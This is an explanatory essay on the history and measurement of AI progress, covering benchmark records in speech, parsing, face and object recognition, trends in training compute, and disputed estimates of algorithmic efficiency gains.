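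SAT solvers decide whether any combination of true and false values can satisfy a long list of logical conditions. Grace measured their progress using results from the 2007, 2009 and 2011 contests, which reused some problems. Her summary gives an improvement of 5 to 15 percent a year, but most of her tables show higher rates. On industrial and handcrafted problems, the best solving time fell by 13 percent a year between 2007 and 2009, when the contests used the same machines, and by 36 percent a year between 2009 and 2011, when the organisers also changed the hardware. Times fell most on the problems that had taken longest at first. If her summary figure is right, SAT solvers improved much more slowly than mixed integer solvers.

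Progress in the two remaining fields, factoring and physics simulation, is harder to interpret. The largest number factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades, but the computing time used to set the records grew about ten-thousandfold. Software and hardware contributed about equally to the gains in physics simulation, though the figures came from a document written to argue for more support for such simulations.

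Grace concluded that better algorithms had typically contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware, or a third to a half of the total gain. The calculation treats the two as separate, but they are not when a method is useful only on a fast machine.

Machine learning was the exception to these steady gains. Grace found "steeply diminishing progress in percentage accuracy over recent decades", although progress on some vision tasks had recently sped up. She quoted the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who had seen the same pattern in work on language, where a nearly trivial program does fairly well, moderate work improves it notably, and a great deal of data and effort then adds only a little. Davis recalled a machine translation researcher who had scored 0.37 on a standard measure when the competition had 0.35, and a colleague who assured him that such a gain was really hard.

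### Speech, parsing and object recognition

The best-known record in machine learning comes from Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers on a set topic. Researchers compare a system's transcript with a careful human one and calculate the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

*The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) reports that a system considered high-performance in 1995 got 43 percent of words wrong, that Cambridge University reached 19.3 percent in 2000, and that IBM won a US government evaluation in 2004 with 15.2 percent. Another group's 1995 paper, quoted in Language Log's *Human parity in conversational speech recognition* (2016), gave a higher figure for that year, about 50 percent, down from about 70 percent not long before.

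IBM's history then skips from the 2004 result to the era of deep learning. A chart by Saon (2017), in *Man vs. Machine in Conversational Speech Recognition*, also has no score between IBM's 2004 system and the first deep networks. Telephone speech had been a standard task in government-sponsored evaluations, but *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017), by researchers at Microsoft, dates those evaluations to about a decade earlier. The record therefore has a gap between 2004 and 2011, which can look like a plateau but doesn't show how fast progress was.

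There is better evidence that the method stood still. According to *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, by Huang, Baker and Reddy, the best systems before 2010 typically combined hidden Markov models with Gaussian mixtures, which describe each speech sound with a blend of bell curves. Saon's team at IBM called 2004 the "height of technological development" for these systems. If the people who held the record thought the method had peaked, progress on this task probably slowed in the following years.

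In 2011, Seide, Li and Yu replaced the Gaussian mixtures with a deep network in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, cutting the error rate from 27.4 percent to 18.5 percent on recordings from a 2003 evaluation. The starting figure is much higher than IBM's 15.2 percent from seven years earlier, but the two are not directly comparable, because the 2011 system went through each recording only once, did not adapt to the speaker, and was tested on different recordings. The drop from 27.4 to 18.5 percent shows what the new method added when everything else was equal. A follow-up paper, *Feature Engineering in Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Conversational Speech Transcription* (Seide, Li and colleagues, 2011), tested the network with the sound-processing techniques that researchers had developed for the older systems. Saon's group credited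 that paper with making Switchboard the standard test for the next generation of systems.

Errors then fell quickly. By 2015 several laboratories could reach 12 to 14 percent with systems much simpler than IBM's 2004 system, and IBM itself reached 8.0 percent. IBM's researchers expected to match human accuracy "within the next decade". A year later, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, reported an error rate of 5.8 percent for Microsoft's system and 5.9 percent for the professional transcribers they had hired.

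IBM disputed that this was human level. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, reported an error rate of 5.5 percent for their own system and 5.1 percent for their human transcribers. IBM matched the human figure later that year. An older, long-quoted estimate of 4 percent for human error turned out to rest on a "personal communication". By 2022 the best published score was 4.3 percent, according to *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022), but the researchers who achieved it acknowledged that they had tuned their system on the test recordings and that most of the speakers also appeared in the training data.

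The 1995 and 2004 scores also come from different recordings than the others, and the 2004 recordings are harder. IBM's best 2017 system had an error rate of 7.7 percent on the 2004 recordings and 5.1 percent on the 2000 test. The fall from 19.3 to 15.2 percent therefore probably understates the progress between 2000 and 2004, and the later fall to 12 to 14 percent with the first deep networks probably overstates how much those networks improved on earlier systems.

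Comparing IBM's two systems on the 2004 recordings avoids this problem. The error rate halved in thirteen years, from 15.2 to 7.7 percent. Between 1995 and 2004 it had fallen from 43 to 15.2 percent, equivalent to halving every six years, although on different tests. By this measure, telephone speech recognition improved more slowly from 2004 to 2017 than in the decade before, even though the later period includes the deep-learning breakthrough. One reason is that the method used before 2011 had peaked. Another is that people disagree about some words in any recording, so no system can get much below the error rate of careful human transcribers.

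The idea of using neural networks for speech recognition predates 2011. In a comment on the Language Log post, the cognitive scientist Athanassios Protopapas recalled a 1996 job interview at BBN, a company with a leading speech group. When he said he wanted to work on the idea, the engineers almost laughed him out of the room. Older methods also remained in use. Huang, Baker and Reddy point out that the deep network replaced only one component, so researchers could keep using decades of earlier work on the rest of the system.

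Error rates, such as those measured on telephone calls, also miss some of the progress in speech recognition during the 1990s. Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program, took fifteen years to develop. According to *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, co-written by a leader of that work, the program's advantage was simpler algorithms that ran in real time on an ordinary desktop computer, rather than a lower error rate. By the end of the decade, dictation programs had vocabularies so large that users could not tell which words were missing.

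Accuracy in **sentence parsing**, in which a program works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, improved more slowly. Grace collected reported accuracies of 60 to 77 percent for 1989, 90 percent for 1992, 92.0 percent for 2005, 90.6 percent for 2007 and 93.2 percent for 2008. Errors fell by about a third in the sixteen years after 1992, from 10 percent to 6.8 percent. At that rate, halving them would take almost thirty years. The textbook from which Grace took the later scores warned that they were not directly comparable, and noted criticism that researchers were fitting their programs too closely to a few collections of text. If they were, the real improvement was smaller still. Parsing is therefore the clearest case in her study of a task that stalled during the lull.

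**Object recognition** had no comparable series until the PASCAL contests began in 2004. Two years earlier, Brooks had named it as a central problem on which the field was completely stuck. Entrants had to identify whether a photograph contained, for example, a car or a dog (classification), and where in the picture it was (detection). The organisers ran some systems on earlier years' photographs to compare results across contests. Scores on the 2009 photographs rose over the following years, but progress in detection was slow in 2011, and results for some kinds of object got worse. Gains were therefore shrinking in the few years shortly before deep learning transformed the field, but the contests provide no evidence about progress in the 1990s.

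### Face recognition on two scales

How one measures the gain can determine whether a record shows a slowdown. Face recognition is a good example, because the US government tested it repeatedly between 1993 and 2010, before deep learning reached the industry. The reports come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency.

In these tests, a program compares two photographs and decides whether they show the same person. A false rejection is a failure to match two pictures of one person, and a false acceptance is a match between pictures of two different people. Developers can always reduce one kind of mistake by allowing more of the other, so NIST held false acceptances at 1 in 1,000 and compared the false rejections.

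*Multiple-Biometric Evaluation (MBE) 2010* (Grother, Quinn and Phillips, 2011) reports a false rejection rate of 0.79 in 1993, 0.54 in 1997 and 0.20 in 2002. In 2006 the rate was 0.01 on new high-quality photographs and 0.026 on the photographs from 2002. In 2010 it was 0.003 on the 2002 photographs.

Newspapers and trade magazines misreported these figures. Route Fifty's *That face! Those eyes! How recognizable?* (2007) reported that the error rate had fallen from "about 0.73 percent" in 1993, when the program had rejected 79 percent of true matches. Government Executive's *Picture This* (2007) gave the right percentages but described them as the rate at which the system wrongly identified innocent people as security risks. Those errors would be false acceptances, and the tests held the false acceptance rate at one in a thousand throughout.

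Measured in percentage points, the false rejection rate fell at nearly the same pace from 1993 to 1997 as from 1997 to 2006. It dropped from 79% to 54% in the first period, about 6.3 points a year, and from 54% to 1% in the second, about 5.9 points a year.

The other natural scale counts how many times the error halved:

number of halvings = log₂(old error ÷ new error)

The error fell from 79 to 54 in four years, which is 0.55 halvings, or 0.14 a year. At that rate it takes more than seven years to halve. It then fell from 54 to 1 in nine years, which is 5.75 halvings, or 0.64 a year, so it halved about every nineteen months. Measured in halvings, progress sped up more than fourfold.

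Part of the acceleration came from better photographs. In *FRVT 2006 and ICE 2006 Large-Scale Results*, Phillips, Scruggs and colleagues (2007) tested the 2006 programs both on new, very detailed pictures taken under controlled lighting and on the small compressed images from 2002. The 1 in 100 figure comes from the new pictures. On the old ones, they estimated that better algorithms alone had improved performance by a factor of four to six, depending on the program. The table uses the old pictures for 2006 and 2010, which makes those results comparable with the 2002 test.

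| Test | False rejections per 100 | Fall since the previous test, points a year | Halvings of the error a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 79 | – | – |
| 1997 | 54 | 6.3 | 0.14 |
| 2002 | 20 | 6.8 | 0.29 |
| 2006 | 2.6 | 4.4 | 0.74 |
| 2010 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.78 |

Face recognition was improving faster than ever by 2010 if judged by the last column, but had nearly stopped improving if judged by the third. Grother and colleagues saw rapid improvement, writing that the error had fallen tenfold in each four-year period since 2002. They put the improvement since 1993 at roughly a thousandfold, but the fall from 0.79 to 0.003 is about 260-fold.

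The early part of the series is the least certain. The 1993 figure comes from a later reconstruction of a program that needed a person to mark where the eyes were. The reconstruction ran on the same pictures as the 1997 program, but the 2002 test used different ones. Grother and colleagues argue that the two sets are comparable because a standard baseline program does about equally well on both. If the 2002 pictures were somewhat easier, the gain between 1997 and 2002 would be smaller than it looks.

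Which scale is better depends on the purpose. An error rate cannot fall below zero, so progress measured in percentage points must eventually slow, even if researchers keep halving the remaining errors every year or two. This explains some of the "steeply diminishing progress" that Grace found in machine learning, and she says that progress which slows by one measure always accelerates by another. Her example is machine translation, where a gain of one point probably matters much more to users at 90 percent accuracy than at 30 percent. Percentage points suit an airport that wants to know how many fewer travellers its officers will have to check by hand. But if the airport can only open automatic gates once mistakes are rare, the later gains matter far more than the early ones.

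Parsing errors, by contrast, fell slowly on both scales. A claim that a field stalled is much stronger when it holds on both.

By 2006 some face recognition programs did as well as people on a narrow test. Phillips and colleagues showed 26 students 80 pairs of face photographs taken under different lighting, each pair for two seconds. Of the seven programs they tested against the students, three did as well or better at every level of false acceptances measured. The researchers had chosen pairs that about half of a group of programs got right, so the result does not cover faces in general. Still, it came six years before the ImageNet contest that made deep learning famous.

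NIST also tests how well programs search a large database for another photograph of the same person. NIST (2018) reported that searches failed to return the matching photograph 5 percent of the time in 2010, 4 percent in 2014 and 0.2 percent in 2018. These rates are not comparable with the earlier series, because finding one face among millions is harder than comparing two pictures, and they also depend on the size and quality of the database. The 2010 report gives a higher failure rate for that year, with the best program failing to rank the right person first among 1.6 million criminal records about 8 percent of the time.

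The face search results also show a lull, but it comes after 2010. From 2010 to 2014 the failure rate fell by one percentage point, or about a third of a halving. Over the next four years it fell by 3.8 points, or more than four halvings, so progress was faster on both scales. NIST credited convolutional networks for the improvement. All the best programs were using them by 2018, and Patrick Grother said the industry had not had them five years earlier. Face search therefore supports the usual story of a sudden rise, but its slow stretch began when, in the other story, the lull was ending.

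### Tests for sudden jumps

The usual story also includes a sudden jump in progress around 2012. The research group AI Impacts has looked for such jumps in the records of many technologies. It fits a trend to past scores and expresses any jump as the number of years that much progress would have taken at the earlier rate. Its main threshold for calling a jump a discontinuity was ten years.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump equal to ten years of progress on the Swedish list between 1984 and 2018. At 50 points a year, such a jump would be 500 points, enough for the new program to score about 95 percent against the old one. The largest jump, in 2008, was equal to four years of progress. Some of it came from hardware, because the association switched to much faster machines that year, which raised the average program's rating by 120 points. But Grace noted that two other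 rating lists, which had not changed their machines, also jumped when a new version of Rybka took the lead. Chess programs therefore improved steadily through the supposed lull and the first years of the boom, with one modest jump in 2008, before deep learning.

In the first two ImageNet contests, in 2010 and 2011, every team labelled at least 25 percent of the photographs wrongly. In 2012 a convolutional network called AlexNet got 16.4 percent wrong, while every other entry still got at least 25 percent wrong. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* found that this improvement equalled three years of earlier progress measured by the raw error rate, four years measured by halvings of the error rate, and six years measured by one divided by the error rate.

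This is weak evidence against a break. Only two contests came before AlexNet, so the earlier trend rests on a single year-to-year change, and AI Impacts calls its shape "entirely ambiguous". On the raw scale, the test could hardly have found a ten-year jump. A fall of about nine points in error counted as three years of progress, so a ten-year jump would have needed a fall of 25 points or more, and only about 25 points of error were left. The result shows that AlexNet was not far ahead of a trend that could not be measured well, which is not enough to show that progress in image recognition was smooth.

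The choice of scale can also make a small gain look large. Grace cites a team that in 2012 reported 15.8 percent accuracy on a harder version of ImageNet with 20,000 categories, and called this a relative improvement of 70 percent. That implies a previous best of about 9 percent. The error rate therefore fell from about 91 percent to 84 percent, a relative reduction of 7 percent.

Researchers in the field did experience 2012 as a break. In a 2013 email that Grace reproduces, Yann LeCun wrote that "the entire CV [computer vision] community was stunned". But according to LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton's team had used convolutional networks and backpropagation training, which were already familiar, with "a few tricks". A very efficient program for graphics processors, chips designed for video games, made the difference. It let the team train a network in about a week on one machine and spend eight months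 trying out variations. The jump came once there was enough computing power and data to use the method.

LeCun's account also shows a limit of Grace's method. Subtracting the hardware's contribution would attribute most of the 2012 gain to faster chips, but the gain also depended on a method from the years when neural networks were out of favour. The computing used to train such systems grew very quickly from then on.

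### Which tasks have records

Grace warned that the problems people report on may be ones where progress is unusually fast or unusually slow, and she recommended treating many of her estimates as optimistic. Skills that are easy to measure may also improve faster than others, especially when researchers compete on the measurement.

Grace's SAT data show how much the choice of problems matters. João Marques-Silva, a researcher in the field, collected old problems to show how fast solvers had improved. One of them took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996. Progress in the contests was far slower. Grace trusts contests more because their problems are set before anyone knows the results, but her contest data begin in 2007 and do not cover the 1990s, the decade the spectacular examples come from.

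Contests can also speed up progress on the task they measure, as the desert race probably did. Phillips and colleagues named the government's tests and challenge problems as one key factor in the rapid fall in face-recognition errors. Before the 2006 test, the government had explicitly asked developers to cut errors tenfold. The US Department of Defense then doubled its yearly spending on biometrics, which includes face and fingerprint recognition, from $377 million in 2007 to $770 million in 2011. Face recognition may have improved quickly because the government wanted better systems after 2001, so its progress doesn't show that tasks without a sponsor or a test improved at the same rate.

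Researchers also tend to move on when a test becomes easy, which biases the record in the opposite direction. In speech recognition, they began with small vocabularies and strict grammar, then moved to newspaper articles read aloud, then to news broadcasts, and then to telephone calls. Each new test started with high error rates, so the newest record makes the technology look poor. Someone who judged the 1990s only by Switchboard, a test of telephone speech, would miss the earlier tests that systems had largely mastered.

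Grace's study has no data series on the abilities Minsky cared about most, such as common sense, and she found no test of how well a single system handles many different tasks. If these abilities did not improve in the 1990s, the benchmark records would not show it. The contests measured the narrow successes that Brooks counted, so it is not surprising that many of the results support him.

Most records also start too late to compare the lull with what came before. The speech scores on Switchboard begin in the early 1990s, the face tests in 1993, the SAT contests in 2002 and the object-recognition contests in 2004. Researchers wrote the first computer parsers in the 1950s, but Grace found no accuracy scores on real text from before 1989. Among her AI tasks, only chess has a reliable record running from the 1960s through the expert-system boom and the AI winter that followed, and the pace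 of progress in chess did not drop.

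## Inputs: computing power and better algorithms

LeCun credited the 2012 ImageNet result largely to fast code for graphics chips. If computing power mattered that much, the amount used to train AI systems should also have changed around 2010. Researchers measure this as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs while training a system. The same measure applies to a learning program of the 1950s and a modern language model, so a single data series can cover seventy years, which no benchmark does.

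### A steeper line after 2010

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022. Their training compute doubled about every 21 months until 2010 and about every 6 months afterward. This is the main numerical evidence for a break around 2010.

To count as a milestone, a system had to learn, come with experimental results and improve on the best earlier performance. It also had to be notable, for example through more than 1,000 citations or its historical importance. Systems from 2020 onwards were too recent for this test, so the team used its own judgement. The learning requirement excludes the expert systems that dominated commercial AI in the 1980s, so the trend before 2010 describes a part of AI that was out of fashion for much of the period.

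Many papers do not report training compute. The team then estimated it in one of two ways:

training compute ≈ operations per example × number of examples × passes through the data

training compute ≈ training time × number of chips × operations per chip per second

The two methods agreed to within a factor of about two on the few papers where the team tried both. That error hardly matters in a series that grows by a factor of many billions. The figures also cover only the final training run, which is a larger problem because researchers usually train many versions first, as AlexNet's team did.

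Only 19 of the systems date from before 2010, about one for every three years, and the doubling time for that period could be anywhere from 17 to 29 months. A single trend line fits the 58 years fairly well, but there are too few systems to show whether the pace changed in the late 1980s. The study therefore supports a change of pace at the end of the supposed lull but gives no sign of one at its start. By this measure, the pace was as slow in the 1960s and during the expert-system boom as in the 1990s.

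Sevilla and colleagues found that growth in the computing power used for training sped up around 2010, but they found no sudden jump. On a chart where each step up is a tenfold increase, their line for the early systems ends at about 200 trillion operations, and the line for the later ones starts at about 700 trillion and climbs much faster. They chose 2010 for historical reasons. Researchers had proposed graphics chips for machine learning by 2005 and trained convolutional networks on them by 2006, and speech recognition specialists turned to deep learning between 2009 and 2012. Starting the new era in 2012 instead hardly changes either growth rate. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* (2024) raised the possibility that growth has been speeding up smoothly over the decades, with no single year marking a break.

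The team did see a jump in late 2015, when large companies began to train systems with 10 to 100 times as much computing power as other systems of the time. The first was AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's DeepMind. The computing power used to train these very large systems doubled about every ten months. The team picked them out by eye, then set a statistical threshold to match, and is not confident that they form a separate group.

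OpenAI had published a faster rate. Its 2018 analysis of 15 systems found a doubling time of 3.4 months since 2012, and a 2019 addendum with ten older systems found about two years for the period before. OpenAI had therefore found the same break, but with a much steeper rise after it. Sevilla and colleagues got a similar figure, 3.7 months, when they limited their own data to the years from AlexNet to the end of 2017. The first very large systems appeared shortly before the end of that period, which makes a single trend line through all the systems steeper. The 3.4-month rate did not last. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, used only 1.5 times as much computing as the largest system of 2017, whereas OpenAI's trend implied an increase of several hundredfold.

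Small differences in doubling time matter a great deal over a decade:

growth = 2^(months ÷ doubling time)

At the old doubling time of 21.3 months, twelve years (144 months) allows 6.8 doublings, roughly a hundredfold increase. At 5.7 months, the team's more exact figure for 2010 to 2022, the same period allows 25 doublings, roughly a forty-millionfold increase.

| Systems | Period | Doubling time in months | Growth over 12 years at that rate |
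|---|---|---|---|
| 19 milestone systems | 1952–2010 | 21.3 | 110-fold |
| 72 milestone systems, without the very large ones | 2010–2022 | 5.7 | 40 millionfold |
| 15 systems in OpenAI's estimate | 2012–2018 | 3.4 | 5.6 trillionfold |
| The largest language models | since 2020 | 5.2 | 220 millionfold |

The last row comes from *Trends in AI*, which the research institute Epoch AI updated on 5 November 2026. Epoch AI took over the 2022 dataset and has expanded it to more than 3,700 models. Its earlier figures were also consistent with later systems when it tested them. Growth of four to five times a year from GPT-3 implies a largest system of 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ operations by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵. The largest run in a mid-2026 summary by Epoch AI was for Grok 4, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations,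 or about 2.5 trillion times the level at which the pre-2010 line ended.

The recent figures are in some ways less certain than the early ones, because companies now disclose less. Epoch AI's *AI models* describes its "confident" estimates as accurate only within a factor of three, and its "speculative" ones within a factor of thirty. A system can now also qualify as notable if it cost more than a million dollars to develop. This criterion would push the trend upwards, but it cannot explain much of a forty-millionfold increase.

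### Flat budgets, then rising ones

Before 2010, training compute grew at close to the pace at which hardware became cheaper. That pace is usually judged by Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If the price of an operation halves every 24 months while training compute doubles every 21.3 months, spending per system rises by only about 4.5 percent a year. With so few early data points, spending could also have been falling slightly. Researchers apparently kept spending a similar amount on computing for each experiment, and training compute grew because hardware improved. This is an inference, since there is no matching series of budgets and Moore's law describes transistor counts, not prices.

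If hardware had kept improving at the same pace after 2010, it would have given a 64-fold increase in twelve years, which leaves a factor of about 600,000 unexplained. The move from ordinary processors to graphics chips explains part of it, but Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) attributes most of the growth since 2010 to higher spending.

According to Epoch AI's latest figures, training costs for leading systems have been rising 3.5-fold a year, and chip performance per dollar has risen 49 percent a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, almost exactly the fivefold annual growth in training compute. If budgets stopped growing, training compute would double about every 20 months, almost the same rate as before 2010. Hardware did not start improving much faster, so the faster growth since then comes mainly from people's willingness to spend more.

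Spending could rise this quickly because it started so low. Epoch AI suggested in 2024 that there was a "compute overhang" between 2010 and 2018, meaning experiments used little of the computing power already available. Once developers saw that larger networks worked better, they could scale up quickly by using more of the existing chips. Training runs beyond about 10²² operations needed large dedicated clusters, and growth in the computing used at the frontier slowed to about fourfold a year. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation. Spending was already large by 2017. One estimate puts the cost of AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo, at $35 million.

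### Why known methods paid off late

Before 2010 there was little reason to spend more on neural networks. LeCun's networks read bank cheques well in the 1990s, but they did badly when he and others tried them on larger and more complex images. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* (2024) compares a network that LeCun described in 1998 with AlexNet. The older network had seven layers and 60,000 adjustable weights, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million. The designs were otherwise similar, as LeCun remarked in 2013. A network a thousand times larger needed far more computing power and examples than were available in 1998.

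The computing power came from chips made for video games. A graphics chip contains hundreds of small processors that draw different parts of the screen at the same time, and backpropagation also splits easily into many small calculations that can be done at once. In 2006 the chip maker Nvidia announced CUDA, software that let programmers use its graphics chips for other work. Investors saw little demand for it, and Nvidia's share price had fallen 70 percent by the end of 2008. Downloads of CUDA declined for three years after 2009.

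AlexNet's team trained the network on two Nvidia gaming cards, hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor could have. The training run took a week, and at a two-hundredth of the speed it would have taken nearly four years. If Moore's law is a fair guide, a processor from 1998 would have been over a hundred times slower again, so a single run would have taken about five centuries.

The examples came from Fei-Fei Li, who became a professor at Princeton in January 2007. She had already built a collection of 9,000 pictures in 101 categories and noticed that vision programs did better with more varied training data. She wanted pictures of every kind of object people commonly encounter. She took her categories from WordNet, a database of 140,000 words, and removed the verbs, adjectives and abstract nouns, which left about 22,000 kinds of object.

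Li planned to find candidate pictures with Google's image search and pay students to check them. She and her graduate student Jia Deng calculated that this would take more than 18 years, so they switched to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and finished in about two years. Three people looked at each of the 14 million pictures.

Many colleagues doubted that the data would be useful. A mentor told Li in 2007 that she had taken the idea "way too far", and she later recalled that "people did not believe in data". When she published ImageNet in 2009, the main computer vision conference accepted it as a poster rather than a talk. Li then turned a smaller version, with 1.4 million pictures in 1,000 categories, into the yearly contest. Entries using support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011 with only small gains, which seemed to support the doubters, and Li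 began to wonder whether ImageNet was too much for most algorithms.

Data alone was not enough in those two years. AlexNet succeeded in 2012 because it combined the pictures and the chips with a type of network from the 1980s. Such networks were already reading cheques in 2002, when Brooks described object recognition as stuck.

Better methods still mattered. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 digit-reading network at its original size and trained it with modern techniques. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reports that this cut its errors by 60 percent. Some of the later progress therefore came from better training methods, which would have helped even the small networks of the lull.

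### Less computing for the same result

Algorithmic progress means getting better results from the same amount of computing. Researchers usually measure it by asking how much less computing a newer method needs to match an older one:

gain = computing the old method needs ÷ computing the new method needs

In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI applied this to image recognition by rebuilding popular open-source networks. By 2019, the best of them could match AlexNet with 44 times less training compute. The compute required had halved about every 15 months, whereas Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain over the same seven years. They also found that a 2017 network needed 61 times less computing than a 2014 one to translate English into French equally well. The 2017 network was a Transformer, a design in which each word of a text can draw directly on all the others. Nearly all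 language models are now based on it.

Ho and colleagues, several of them at Epoch AI, made the best-known estimate for language models. They gathered more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text, in which a model has to predict the next word. They started from a formula that relates the prediction error to the number of weights N and the amount of training text D:

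error = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

E is the error that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants. They then assumed that better methods make each weight and each word of training text count for more by a fixed percentage each year, and estimated that percentage from the data. The computing needed for a given result halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If that rate held from 2014 to 2023, the total gain was 22,000-fold.

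Actual computing power grew about a millionfold over those years, so it contributed more than better methods did. Ho and colleagues also divided up the improvement another way and attributed 60 to 95 percent of it to scale. They cautioned that no pair of models in their data shows a 22,000-fold gain, because nobody trained huge language models in 2014.

There is no comparable estimate for neural networks before 2012, so these figures cannot show that algorithmic progress sped up. Algorithms were already improving quickly in other parts of computing. Ho and colleagues cite a comparison of versions of CPLEX, the solver in Grace's study, on linear programming, a simpler relative of mixed integer programming. CPLEX became more than 1,000 times faster on these problems between 1988 and 1995, at the start of the supposed lull. That is a doubling about every eight months, the same rate as for language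 models in the deep-learning era.

### What the efficiency figures measure

Several researchers have since questioned whether language-model methods improved 22,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) varied one component of a small Transformer at a time and measured how much computing each version needed to reach the same result. Most changes reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the tested improvements reduced it by a factor of 7.9 compared with a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, the 1997 design that the Transformer replaced. Adding published estimates for changes they did not test brought the total gain to less than 100-fold.

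They then trained LSTM networks and Transformers of several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about 8 times less computing than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending these curves to the computing budgets of 2023 gave a 352-fold advantage. A 2022 correction to how developers divided computing between larger networks and more training text gave another 3.7-fold gain, and all the other changes together gave 2.6-fold. These gains multiply to about 3,400-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes account for 88 percent of the total, and both are worth more at larger scale.

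On this account, much of what looked like a steady supply of new ideas was a few old ideas yielding more as models grew. The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives a simple example. Suppose that developers had adopted the Transformer in 2018 and then changed only the size of their models until 2025. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold with scale, the method of Ho and colleagues would record tenfold algorithmic progress, although nobody had improved an algorithm.

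The choice of baseline can therefore determine the measured rate of algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large Transformers that all use the same extra technique, which gives a twofold gain. For this series, the measured improvement in algorithms is about 63 percent a year against the LSTM but zero against an ordinary Transformer.

Anson Ho, one of the lead researchers on the eight-month estimate, accepts part of this criticism. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he calls nearly all existing estimates misleading, including his own. He thinks better training data, some of it produced by stronger models, explains much of the gain. But he also points out that Gundlach and colleagues trained their models with at most about 10¹⁸ operations and extended the curves to 10²³, "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude".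 His best guess is about a tenfold gain a year, which is faster than his original estimate, with a likely range of 2 to 50.

Estimates that include recent systems can be even higher. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found gains of 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025. It measured how quickly models trained with less computing matched existing abilities, and it counted improvements made after the main training run. A model that learns from a stronger model's answers can catch up with far less computing of its own, so part of this gain reflects computing that others used to build the stronger model.

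Comparing actual training costs avoids some of these problems. In 2019 OpenAI spent about $43,000 training its language model GPT-2. Karpathy's nanochat, a small open-source program, matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after about $73 of training. The cost therefore fell about 600-fold in seven years, halving about every nine months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better data for 8, better learning methods for 5 and more efficient use of the chips for 2.5. This split is much less certain than the total, and its writer has no experience of training language models.

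The dispute also affects how to judge the years before 2010. According to Ho's reading of the same experiments, the Transformer was only about six times more efficient than the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations, and the pre-2010 trend had not reached that many operations. Someone who had invented the Transformer in 1995 might have seen little reason to prefer it. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a team from the University of Chicago, likewise reports that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of computing power to develop and test. Researchers with little computing power could therefore have been unable to tell their good ideas from mediocre ones.

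### More computing is not the same as more capability

Training compute measures effort, and each additional unit improves performance less. Gundlach and colleagues found that the avoidable part of a language model's prediction error falls in proportion to computing raised to the power of −0.093, so ten times as much computing removes only about 19 percent of it. Over twelve years, computing would grow a hundredfold at the old rate, removing about 35 percent of the avoidable error, and forty-millionfold at the new rate, removing about 80 percent. Another team's exponent of −0.154 gives 51 and 93 percent. These calculations stretch the formula well beyond the range of the experiments, but with any exponent this small, input growth that differs by a factor of several hundred thousand produces a much smaller difference in results.

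A lower prediction error also does not translate into practical ability at a fixed rate. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, reported that xAI had trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI put more of its effort into further training a smaller model. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a 2025 analysis of this change. The figures also leave out the computing a model uses each time it answers a question, which developers have increasingly raised to get better answers.

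The mismatch also existed before 2010. In the government's face recognition tests, the error rate halved about every sixteen months between 2002 and 2010, while training compute across the field was still growing at the old rate.

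## Measurements of recent systems: is the burst real?

Training compute shows how much effort companies put into AI, but to judge whether there has been a burst we also need to measure what the resulting systems can do. The most widely used measures come from Epoch AI and from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Both find that the leading language models are improving quickly, and that the pace has picked up since about 2024, but economy-wide figures show little that is unusual.

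### How METR measures a time horizon

Researchers still replace a benchmark once it becomes easy, as they did in speech recognition, and nobody can compare the old scores with the new ones. The newsletter Second Thoughts complained in *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* that this leaves "nothing to draw a long-term trend line on".

METR avoided the problem by rating each task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. In March 2025 it introduced the time horizon, the task length at which an AI system succeeds on half of its attempts. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

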